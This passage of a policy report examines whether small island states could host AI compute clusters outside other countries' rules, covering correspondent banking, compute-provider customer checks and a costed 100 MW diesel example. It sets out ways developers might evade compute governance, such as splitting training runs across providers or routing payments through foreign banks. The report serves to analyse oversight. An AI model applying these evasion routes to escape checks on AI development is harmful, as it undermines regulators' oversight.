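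Trinidad and Tobago signed its two memoranda on 10 July 2026, and its prime minister's office said the US government had helped bring the parties together (Gibbs, 2026, *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*). One is with EY (Ernst & Young), an accounting and consulting firm that wants outside partners to help develop the site.

The columnist Ian Narine pointed out in the Trinidad Guardian's *About those AI data centres* (2026) that nobody had publicly named the EY project's developer, financier, operator or main customer. He added that a memorandum does not show that anyone has raised the money or secured land and power. Hummingbird has given more detail, including that it aims to start operating in early 2028. But it had not chosen a power source and told the Trinidad Guardian it would assess on-site generation and renewable energy.

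The Trinidad Guardian's *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret* (2026) reported that the government had already equipped a "Tier 4" data centre at an undisclosed location. Narine dismissed talk of a secret data centre as spurious. Tier 4 is a rating for reliability rather than computing power, so the centre, if it exists, is not necessarily a large AI cluster.

Jamaica's plan is the newest and vaguest. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andrew Holness, announced a memorandum with investors he did not name. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that a minister had to reassure the public that there was no deal yet. On 4 December Holness described a privately funded special economic zone worth several billion US dollars, centred on an AI "data campus". Such zones usually offer lower taxes and simpler customs procedures, but not exemption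 from the host country's criminal law or from foreign export controls.

According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness sheds light on AI infrastructure MOU* (2026), the campus would draw no power from the national grid and would use treated wastewater for cooling. A government agency will spend six months studying the plan, including who the investor is, before the cabinet decides. Holness called the memorandum "purely exploratory".

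None of these projects is known to be both large and outside other countries' rules. American companies lead the plans in Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago, and the US government has taken an interest in both countries' plans. The investor in Jamaica's campus could come from any country, but Jamaica's government has not offered to shield the campus from foreign law.

### Which purchases need a local bank

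Nobody has announced which banks these projects would use, but their ownership suggests who would make most of the payments. Guyana's project is the easiest to trace.

| Purchase in Guyana | Likely path of the payment | Must a local bank send money abroad? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI machines | None into or out of Guyana; Cerebras brings its own | No |
| Foreign cooling and electrical equipment | Cerebras's bank → supplier's bank | No |
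| Gas or electricity | Cerebras's bank → seller's bank, possibly in Guyana | No |
| Wages, local builders and taxes | Cerebras's bank → bank in Guyana → recipients | No, but it must be able to receive money |
| The government's own power plant | Government or its lender → contractor | Possibly |

Chips are normally the most expensive purchase in an AI cluster. No Guyanese bank would have to pay for them, because Cerebras would pay its manufacturers as it does for machines it installs elsewhere.

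The project would still need a bank in Guyana for wages, taxes and local contractors. If every local bank lost its dollar accounts, Cerebras could have trouble getting money into the country. Such trouble is less likely to stop a project than a blocked chip purchase, because the sums are smaller and a single bank with a working foreign account could receive them. In the IMF's 2016 survey, half of Guyana's banks had lost correspondent banks, but payments were delayed rather than stopped.

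Cerebras's local spending could help Guyana's banks by bringing in dollars that they could sell to importers. If Cerebras paid a state company for gas through a Guyanese bank, those payments would bring in dollars too. An island that had to import fuel for its data centre would keep less of that money.

The state has to pay for the government's power plant whether or not the data centre goes ahead. Kaieteur News (2026), a Guyanese newspaper, reports an unconfirmed claim that a bank based in Puerto Rico helped arrange the financing. A foreign lender can often pay a contractor directly, so even a government purchase does not have to be paid through a local bank.

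In Trinidad and Tobago, where the payments come from depends on who will own the sites. If EY's partners are foreign companies, they could pay from abroad, as Cerebras would. If the government or a local company took a large stake, part of the payment for chips might have to go through a local bank. The 2016 survey suggests that Trinidad and Tobago would be better placed than Guyana to make such a payment, since only 17% of Trinidad and Tobago's banks had lost correspondents.

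Jamaica's unnamed investor would probably also pay from abroad, but its bank would need to know who owned the investing company and where the money came from before sending several hundred million dollars to a chip maker. With solar panels and batteries, the investor would spend more on foreign equipment at the start and less on imported fuel later, so losing a bank account after construction would do less damage.

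### Why banks have no rule against computing

Banks have no compliance reason to avoid a customer just because it runs an AI data centre. No body like FATF is known to list countries for lax AI rules, and a bank does not face a fine when its customer trains a powerful model in a country that allows it.

In the earlier invented example, a correspondent bank needed a margin of 0.375% to break even on a tiny country. If a data haven added $1 billion a year of payments without changing the chance of a penalty, that margin would fall to about 0.11%. The island's banks would be cheaper to serve, so a correspondent thinking only about profit should welcome the haven.

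A bank may still object to a particular payment if the buyer is under sanctions or hides its owners, if the sum is unusually large for the island, or if the sale might break American export controls. Banks also sometimes refuse payments before any rule requires it, as American card issuers did with Antigua's casinos. But those issuers faced unpaid bills and lawsuits, and computing has not caused banks similar trouble so far.

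### Should computing providers check customers as banks do?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving computing providers, the companies that supply computing power to AI developers, duties similar to those that banks have under anti-money-laundering rules. They suggest four roles for the providers:

1. Protect AI models and data from theft and attack.
2. Keep records of who uses large amounts of computing.
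3. Verify customers' identities and some facts about what they are doing.
4. Limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

The proposal targets the most advanced AI systems. Heim and colleagues want it to cover customers whose computing work costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so it would not affect an island shop that rents a web server. They also want it to cover companies that run their own data centres, since an AI developer could otherwise avoid the checks by acting as its own provider.

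| | Banks | Computing providers under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom they check | All customers | Customers that use very large amounts of computing |
| What they can see | Who pays whom, how much and the stated purpose | Who pays for the computing, how much they use and the general type of work |
| What is hard to see | Whether the stated purpose is true | What data trained a model, or whether a particular safety test took place |
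| What they can do | Refuse a payment, close an account, report the customer | Restrict access, report the customer |
| International oversight | FATF sets standards and lists countries | No comparable body |

Heim and colleagues think most of this is technically feasible. Providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. They could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing it has used. Checking more detailed claims would currently require access to the customer's code and data.

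Banks and computing providers would also act at different times. A bank can stop a chip purchase before the chips reach the island but has little power over them once the supplier has been paid, whereas a provider can cut off a customer years later. Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that American operators give Washington some influence over chips already abroad.

The United States began to introduce part of this system in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order on cyberattacks, so the revocation did not by itself rule them out. The wider scheme, in which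 providers would also verify what customers do and enforce AI rules, remains a proposal.

Privacy is one of the main objections. A company may not want its provider to monitor work that contains trade secrets or personal data, and foreign governments may not want an American provider reporting their activities to the US government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American providers could lose business abroad as a result. They suggest collecting only high-level information and developing technical methods that let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

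Customers could also try to disguise their work, as Antigua's casinos did when they relabelled their card payments. A developer might split a large training run between several providers so that none of them saw its full size. Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved technical problems. Critics also worry that compliance costs could reduce competition by favouring the largest providers. The researchers expect this effect to be limited, since only a few companies can supply computing on the scale they have in mind.

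The objection most relevant to data havens is that AI developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. If only the United States adopted it, the rules could still cover Cerebras's site in Guyana because the operator is American. They would be much harder to apply to a locally owned data centre that already had its chips.

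Governments faced the same problem with money laundering, and they responded partly by listing countries and making banks treat them as riskier. They could likewise list countries that let computing providers skip the checks. Correspondent banks would then have a reason to ask whether a payment was for an AI cluster. If a correspondent decided that leaving would cost less than asking, the island's other customers would lose its services too.

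## A worked example: paying for a 100-megawatt AI cluster on an island

A cluster of 100 megawatts (MW), the size Cerebras plans in Guyana, would cost about $3 billion to build. If it ran on diesel, the fuel would cost roughly $310 million a year. A foreign company could pay almost all of this from its own bank abroad. If a locally owned company paid through an island bank, more than nine tenths of the money would have to leave the island through that bank's correspondent.

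### What the cluster costs to build

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates data centre costs, gives a typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Total facility power includes cooling and other overheads as well as the chips. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost $3.0 billion. By Epoch's split, about $2.05 billion would go on servers and networking, and about $950 million on buildings, land and electrical works.

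Other estimates are higher. In October 2026, the research firm Bernstein put the cost at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the type of chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). In June it had estimated $47.3 billion for Nvidia's newest system, a figure it later cut partly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. Nvidia's own estimate in 2025 was $50 billion to $60 billion, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. So the cluster might cost from $3 billion to $6 billion. The example uses the lowest figure, which is the easiest for an island bank to handle.

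The machines would take up little space. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* cites Bernstein's estimate that a gigawatt supports 3,557 of Nvidia's racks, each with 72 AI chips. At that rate, a 100 MW site would support about 356 racks and 25,600 chips.

Epoch's costs are for places with an electricity grid that can supply the site. Few small islands have such a grid, so the example adds an assumed $150 million for a power plant.

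### What a year of diesel costs

A site that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A good diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per litre, so the cluster would burn 219 million litres a year, or 600,000 litres a day.

The price of those litres is less certain. In Singapore, which supplies much of the Pacific's fuel, marine gasoil (similar to diesel) cost $1,263 a tonne on 3 November, according to Ship & Bunker's *Singapore VLSFO Prices Above $1,000/mt for the First Time Since March* (2026). That is about $1.07 a litre, excluding shipping to the island and the importer's margin.

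Fiji's pump price includes both, along with taxes and the filling station's margin. Diesel on the main island is capped at FJ$3.87 a litre from 1 December (Ratucadra, 2026, *Cooking gas, petrol costs rise ahead of December holidays*). A cluster's operator would buy in bulk and pay less. In a price order from the Fijian Competition and Consumer Commission (2025), the bulk price before value added tax was 83% of the pump price. At the same ratio, the bulk price today would be about FJ$3.21 a litre, or US$1.41 at roughly 44 US cents to the Fiji dollar.

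| Price used | US dollars per litre | Cost of 219 million litres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiji, bulk diesel, early 2025 | $0.89 | $196 million |
| Singapore, marine gasoil, November 2026 | $1.07 | $235 million |
| Fiji, bulk diesel, December 2026 (estimate) | $1.41 | $310 million |
| Fiji, pump diesel, December 2026 | $1.70 | $373 million |
| American Samoa, pump diesel, second quarter of 2026 | $1.91 | $419 million |

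The last row uses the price of $7.24 a gallon given in Samoa News' *Fuel prices ease across several Pacific Island nations despite ongoing supply pressures*. The $310 million estimate seems the best guide to what an island buyer would pay now, although a large buyer might negotiate a lower price or import its own fuel.

Diesel prices are high because of the war between the United States and Iran, but they may not stay high. The Business Times' *Diesel's slump offers brief respite from global energy turmoil* (2026) reports that diesel cargoes in Asia were selling below benchmark prices in late November, a sign of ample supply. But EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US retail diesel will fall only from $5.25 a gallon in 2026 to $5.03 in 2027, still well above the 2025 price of $3.66.

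Fuel oil, a heavier product that some Pacific utilities already burn, would be cheaper than diesel. The low-sulphur grade cost $1,003.50 a tonne in Singapore on the day that gasoil cost $1,263. Fuel oil contains slightly less energy per tonne, so the saving would be about 17%, or $40 million a year at Singapore prices. The owner would need engines that can burn it. The fuel would still come from abroad, so the payments would follow the same path as for diesel.

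Both fuels look expensive compared with mainland grid power. At the American industrial rate of 8.34 cents per kWh, which Epoch AI uses in its model of yearly costs, 876 GWh would cost $73 million. An owner who chose a diesel-powered island would pay nearly $240 million a year more. Few companies would accept that unless they were escaping a rule that cost them even more.

The extra cost matters less than it would in most industries because the chips are expensive and wear out fast. Epoch converts capital costs into yearly ones by multiplying the cost of servers by 0.24 and the cost of buildings by 0.13. For this cluster, that comes to about $620 million a year, twice the diesel bill.

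### The same sums beside four small economies

These amounts are enormous for most small states. Most of the national figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the mid-2020s, not official 2026 totals, and some could be off by a fifth or more. The exceptions are Vanuatu's GDP, which is derived from an IMF estimate of potential output (154 billion vatu) in Vanuatu Business Review's *Vanuatu’s 2026 Rebound*, and the figure for Nauru's banks, which is the A$42 million that Bendigo's customers there had on deposit in 2016.

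| | Nauru | Vanuatu | Fiji | Belize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | $160 million | $1.3 billion | $6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Goods imports per year | $100 million | $500 million | $3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Bank assets | $30 million (deposits, 2016) | $1.5 billion | $6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Generating capacity | 20 MW | 40 MW | 350 MW | 200 MW |
| Building cost as a share of GDP | 1,900% | 230% | 50% | 86% |
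| Yearly diesel as a share of goods imports | 310% | 62% | 10% | 22% |

Nauru could not pay for such a project from its own economy under any arrangement. The IMF put the country's current account surplus, roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, at 6.2% of GDP in the 2024 financial year. That is about $10 million, which would buy 12 days of diesel for the cluster.

The Reserve Bank of Vanuatu describes the country's banks as sound and highly liquid, but the servers alone would cost more than those banks' total assets. A Vanuatu bank could not lend enough to buy them, though it could still pass on money that an investor sent from abroad.

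Fiji comes closest to being able to absorb the cluster, but even there the fuel would be a burden if Fijians had to supply the dollars. The IMF's *Republic of Fiji* (2026) already warns that higher fuel costs will add to the pressure on the country's foreign reserves. A foreign owner would bring its own dollars and probably ease that pressure a little by spending some of them locally.

### A five-year budget

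The share of spending that needs a correspondent bank depends on running costs as well as chip costs. The budget below covers construction and five years of operation, about as long as AI servers stay useful. The figures for the power plant and the last three rows are assumptions, as is the split of construction costs.

| Item | Cost over five years | Share | Paid to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and networking | $2,050 million | 40% | Foreign suppliers |
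| Foreign building materials, cooling and electrical equipment | $800 million | 16% | Foreign suppliers |
| Power plant | $150 million | 3% | Foreign suppliers |
| Diesel | $1,550 million | 31% | Foreign suppliers or a local importer |
| Local construction work | $150 million | 3% | Local firms and workers |
| Spare parts and visiting technicians | $200 million | 4% | Foreign suppliers |
| Wages and local services | $75 million | 1% | Local people and firms |
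| Taxes and fees | $100 million | 2% | The host government |

The total is about $5.1 billion, of which 94% goes abroad and 6% stays on the island. Bernstein's analysts think even the largest data centres need only eight to ten staff. That seems too low for an island site with its own power plant, so the budget includes $15 million a year for wages and services. Doubling that amount would hardly change the shares.

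### Route one: a foreign parent pays from its own bank

Suppose a company in Singapore owns the cluster through a subsidiary on the island. The parent company's bank pays the chip maker, the builders of the power plant and the fuel trader. None of these payments passes through an island bank, so the project doesn't need a local bank to send money abroad.

The remaining 6% has to reach local workers, firms and the government. To pay them, the parent needs at least one bank on the island that can receive dollars, or a foreign-owned bank with an office there.

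Fuel can complicate this because many islands buy theirs through a local distributor, and small ones often get it through a larger neighbour. Samoa News reports that Fiji re-exports fuel from Singapore to Tuvalu, Tonga and the Cook Islands. According to the Fijian Competition and Consumer Commission's *April 2026 Fuel Price Determination* (2026), only three fuel suppliers operate in Fiji. If the parent paid an island distributor, and the distributor paid its own supplier through a local bank, 31% of the spending would again depend on a correspondent bank. The parent could avoid this by paying the foreign fuel trader directly, and a buyer of 219 million litres a year could probably insist on that.

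### Route two: a local company pays through an island bank

Now suppose an island company owns the cluster and uses a locally owned bank. All the foreign payments, 94% of the total, go out through that bank's correspondent. The money to build the site must first come in, probably from foreign investors, so the correspondent would see about $3 billion arrive and soon leave again. Money launderers also move large sums through small banks this way, so a compliance officer would want a convincing explanation.

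The project would make the account profitable for the correspondent only during construction. In the earlier invented example, the correspondent earned $200,000 a year from a tiny country, at a margin of 0.05%, against costs of $1.5 million. If the whole cluster were built in one year and looked no riskier than the island's other business, the correspondent would earn another $1.5 million that year and make a small profit. After that, the cluster would send only about $350 million a year abroad for fuel and parts. The correspondent's total revenue would fall to $375,000 a year and it would lose more than $1.1 million a year, so the account would be least secure after the owner had spent the $3 billion.

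A local owner can reduce its dependence on the island bank in two ways. A foreign lender can pay the chip maker and the equipment suppliers directly, which takes 59% of the spending away from the island bank and leaves 35% with it. The company can also open its own account abroad if a foreign bank will accept it as a customer. A major Belizean exporter had done this before the closures there. The company's payments then follow the same path as a foreign parent's, so local ownership doesn't by itself make a project dependent on a correspondent.

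### Route three: the host government pays

A government has options that a private company lacks, but they vary by country. Fiji, Vanuatu and Belize have central banks with accounts abroad. Nauru has no central bank, so its government would rely mainly on Commonwealth Bank.

If the government buys the cluster outright through its central bank, nearly the same 94% of payments depend on the central bank's correspondent banks. If a foreign lender pays the suppliers during construction, the share falls to about 35%, mostly for fuel. Taxes are left out because the government would be paying itself.

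The drawback is that a correspondent bank that objected to the cluster might close an account the government uses for everything else, including paying for medicine and foreign debt. Belize's central bank ran a similar risk when it handled payments for private banks. A cautious finance ministry would keep the cluster's money in a separate company with its own bank, but the project would then be in the same position as a privately owned one.

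### What stops when the correspondent leaves

Suppose the last dollar correspondent leaves the island once the cluster is running. The consequences depend on the payment.

| Payment | Foreign parent | Local company, island bank only | Host government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Continues | Stops | Stops, unless a lender pays directly |
| Fuel | Continues, if the parent pays a foreign trader | Stops when credit and stocks run out | Stops, unless the central bank still has an account |
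| Spare parts | Continues | Stops | Stops, unless the central bank still has an account |
| Wages | May be delayed, because dollars cannot come in | Continues while local deposits last | Continues in local currency |
| Taxes | May be delayed | Continues while local deposits last | Does not apply |

The timing of a closure would matter more than the total loss. A closure before the chips are ordered can prevent the project from starting. Once the chips are on the island, the cluster can run for years without new ones, though it would slowly shrink. If one server in twenty failed each year, nine months without spare parts would put about 4% of the servers out of action.

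Fuel is more urgent. A bank that loses a correspondent normally takes six to nine months to arrange another, according to the World Bank, and islands hold far less than six months' worth of fuel. Fiji's government said in March 2026 that it had 20 to 45 days' worth, depending on the product (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2026). The Cook Islands had 20 days' worth left on 30 March, with a shipment due in early April, according to Pasifika TV's *How heavily fuel-reliant Pacific Islands are handling the Iran war crisis*. Tonga said it had enough diesel to generate electricity for about three months.

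These numbers are not very reliable. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that the Solomon Islands' prime minister put his country's supply at 20 to 30 days, while the Solomon Islands Government (2026) put it at 40 to 50 days, or 50 to 90 counting shipments on their way. The Australian National University said that before the crisis, Tonga, the Cook Islands and Tuvalu normally held about a month's supply, and Kiribati held less.

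National stocks would also run down much faster with the cluster connected. A month's diesel for Nauru's power stations might last less than a week if the island also had to feed a site with five times their capacity. The owner would have to keep its own reserve:

- One month takes 18 million litres of storage and costs about $26 million to fill.
- Six months takes 110 million litres and costs about $155 million.
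- Nine months takes 164 million litres and costs about $230 million.

If a local owner has one month of fuel in the tanks and its bank loses its only correspondent bank, the cluster could be idle for five to eight months. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. If an interruption cost as much per month as a late opening, five to eight idle months would cost roughly $200 million to $330 million.

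Storing nine months of fuel looks cheap by comparison. The owner would eventually burn the diesel, so the real cost is the tanks and the interest on the money tied up. At 10%, that interest would be $23 million a year. An owner that thought it had even a one in ten chance of losing its bank each year should seriously consider building the tanks, though they would need a lot of land, which is scarce on Nauru.

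Six to nine months is also close to a worst case. Belize's importers found other ways to pay while their banks looked for new correspondents, and a fuel trader might extend credit to a large customer. Fiji and Vanuatu belong to the World Bank's back-up scheme, but Nauru and Belize do not. A dollar stablecoin could help only if the owner earned tokens abroad and the trader accepted them.

The monthly fuel bill of $26 million is also small enough for an ordinary correspondent bank to handle. It would fit within the combined limit of $50 million a month that two correspondents set for one Belizean bank. Paying for the servers under that limit would take 41 months.

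An island can also run short of fuel when its payments are working. Fiji's ceiling on diesel prices more than doubled between February and early June 2026, as Samoa News' *A timeline of how the fuel crisis has impacted the Pacific* records, and Tuvalu declared a state of emergency and restricted electricity use. A government in that position would have to choose whether to supply electricity to the cluster or to its own residents.

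### Would the parent's own bank refuse?

The main objection to paying through a foreign parent is that the parent's bank, in Singapore or New York, might find out what the cluster is for and refuse to make the payments. The project would then fail, and the island's correspondent banks would hardly matter.

The parent's bank would find out fairly easily. It has to understand its customers' business, and a payment of several hundred million dollars to a chip maker would come with an invoice and a delivery address. The bank would ask why a company wanted to run chips on an island where electricity cost four times as much as in the United States. The honest answer, that the company wanted to avoid regulation, would concern the bank's compliance department.

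Several things could lead it to refuse:

- *Sanctions.* Under the US Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as sanctioned if sanctioned people together own half or more of it, even if no list names it.
- *Chip export controls.* A bank would want evidence that the sale complied with the rules of the US Commerce Department, which administers these controls.
- *Hidden owners.* The study for the Pacific Islands Forum notes that criminals may use the islands to conceal who owns a company, so a bank would look hard at any layer of local companies.
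- *A false description.* A parent that told its bank it was building an ordinary cloud business could lose its accounts when the truth came out, even if the cluster was legal.
- *Illegal customers.* If the cluster served people whom the bank's own country had forbidden to use it, the bank might be handling the proceeds of a crime.
- *Bad publicity.* A serious incident involving a model trained on the island could make a bank drop the owner without any change in the law.

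Sanctions and export controls differ from the other reasons because they apply to every bank in the countries that impose them. If the payment would break the law, changing banks helps only if the new bank is outside that law's reach, and dollar payments usually fall under US law. The other reasons are matters of judgement, so another bank may decide differently.

How much risk a bank will accept depends on what it earns from the customer. A large technology company might bring its bank $10 million a year from all its business. If the penalty were $500 million, as in the earlier example, the bank would keep the company on purely financial grounds unless the project raised the yearly chance of a penalty by more than 2 percentage points. A new company set up only to own the cluster would bring in about $1.5 million during construction, at the same margin of 0.05%, and $175,000 a year afterwards.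 On the same grounds, its bank should drop it if the project raised the chance of a penalty by more than 0.3 percentage points in the first year, or 0.035 percentage points a year after that. These numbers are invented, but a bank would plausibly treat the two customers very differently.

The cases partly support both sides. American card issuers turned away Antigua's casinos before federal law required it, but no bank is known to have refused HavenCo, which may have been too small to notice.

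More recently, the IMF (2025) said that Vanuatu needed to deal with the risks from its sale of citizenship and from virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, to keep its correspondent banking relationships. A cluster whose customers paid in cryptocurrency would add to the risk from virtual assets, even if nobody objected to the computing.

The objection is therefore strong against a secretive owner with a single bank, and much weaker against a large company with accounts in several countries. Such a company can move the payments to another bank if one is merely uncomfortable with them. But it also has more to lose, because a bank that disliked the island project could threaten the credit that the rest of the company relied on. The company might then give up the project even if the bank never blocked a payment.

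The parent's bank would be reacting to the project, not to the size of the island's market. A clear licence, named owners and evidence of safe operation might change its decision, but better supervision on the island would do little.

### One megawatt and one gigawatt

Changing the cluster's size affects the answer more than any correction to the costs would. The table scales everything in proportion to size, although small sites usually cost more per megawatt.

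| | 1 MW | 100 MW | 1 gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building cost | $30 million | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Of which servers and networking | $21 million | $2.05 billion | $20.5 billion |
| AI chips | About 260 | About 25,600 | About 256,000 |
| Diesel per day | 6,000 litres | 600,000 litres | 6 million litres |
| Diesel per year | $3.1 million | $310 million | $3.1 billion |
| Time to pay for the servers at $50 million a month | Less than a month | 41 months | 34 years |

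At 1 MW, a local company could realistically pay through an island bank. A $21 million order would still look strange coming from Nauru, where it would equal about two thirds of Bendigo's deposits there in 2016, but a bank in Fiji or Belize could send it in a few instalments. The owner could store nine months of diesel, about 1.6 million litres. If the correspondent bank left, a site this small could keep running until the island bank found another. It would be far too small to train a leading AI model.

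At 1 gigawatt, diesel is impractical. A tanker carrying 40,000 tonnes would have to arrive about every eight days, and the yearly fuel bill would be as large as all of Fiji's goods imports. The owner would need another power source, probably a very large one built for the purpose. Only a major company or a wealthy government could raise $30 billion for the site, and its own banks would make the payments. A local bank would at most handle wages and taxes. The owner would be far too visible to hide the project's purpose from its lenders.

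### Which assumptions change the result

The share of spending that goes abroad changes little under different cost estimates. It rises from 94% to 96% at Nvidia's upper figure of $6 billion for 100 MW. It would be 95% if the price of diesel doubled and 92% if the price halved.

The fuel bill depends more on how much of the cluster's capacity is used. Epoch assumes that a data centre uses 71% on average, which would cut the diesel to about 155 million litres and $220 million a year. A reserve meant to last a month at full capacity would then last six weeks. With less efficient generators that produce 3.5 kWh per litre, the cluster would need 250 million litres a year to run at full capacity.

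The location of the paying account matters most. Moving it from an island bank to one in Singapore cuts the share of spending that needs a local correspondent from 94% to zero, even if the owner, equipment and fuel stay the same. The choice of fuel importer matters second most, because using a local distributor can bring 31% of the spending back into the island's banking system.

Replacing diesel with solar panels and batteries would shift spending from running costs to construction. A local owner would then need its bank's correspondent to handle even larger payments at the start, but losing the correspondent later would cause little more than a shortage of spare parts.
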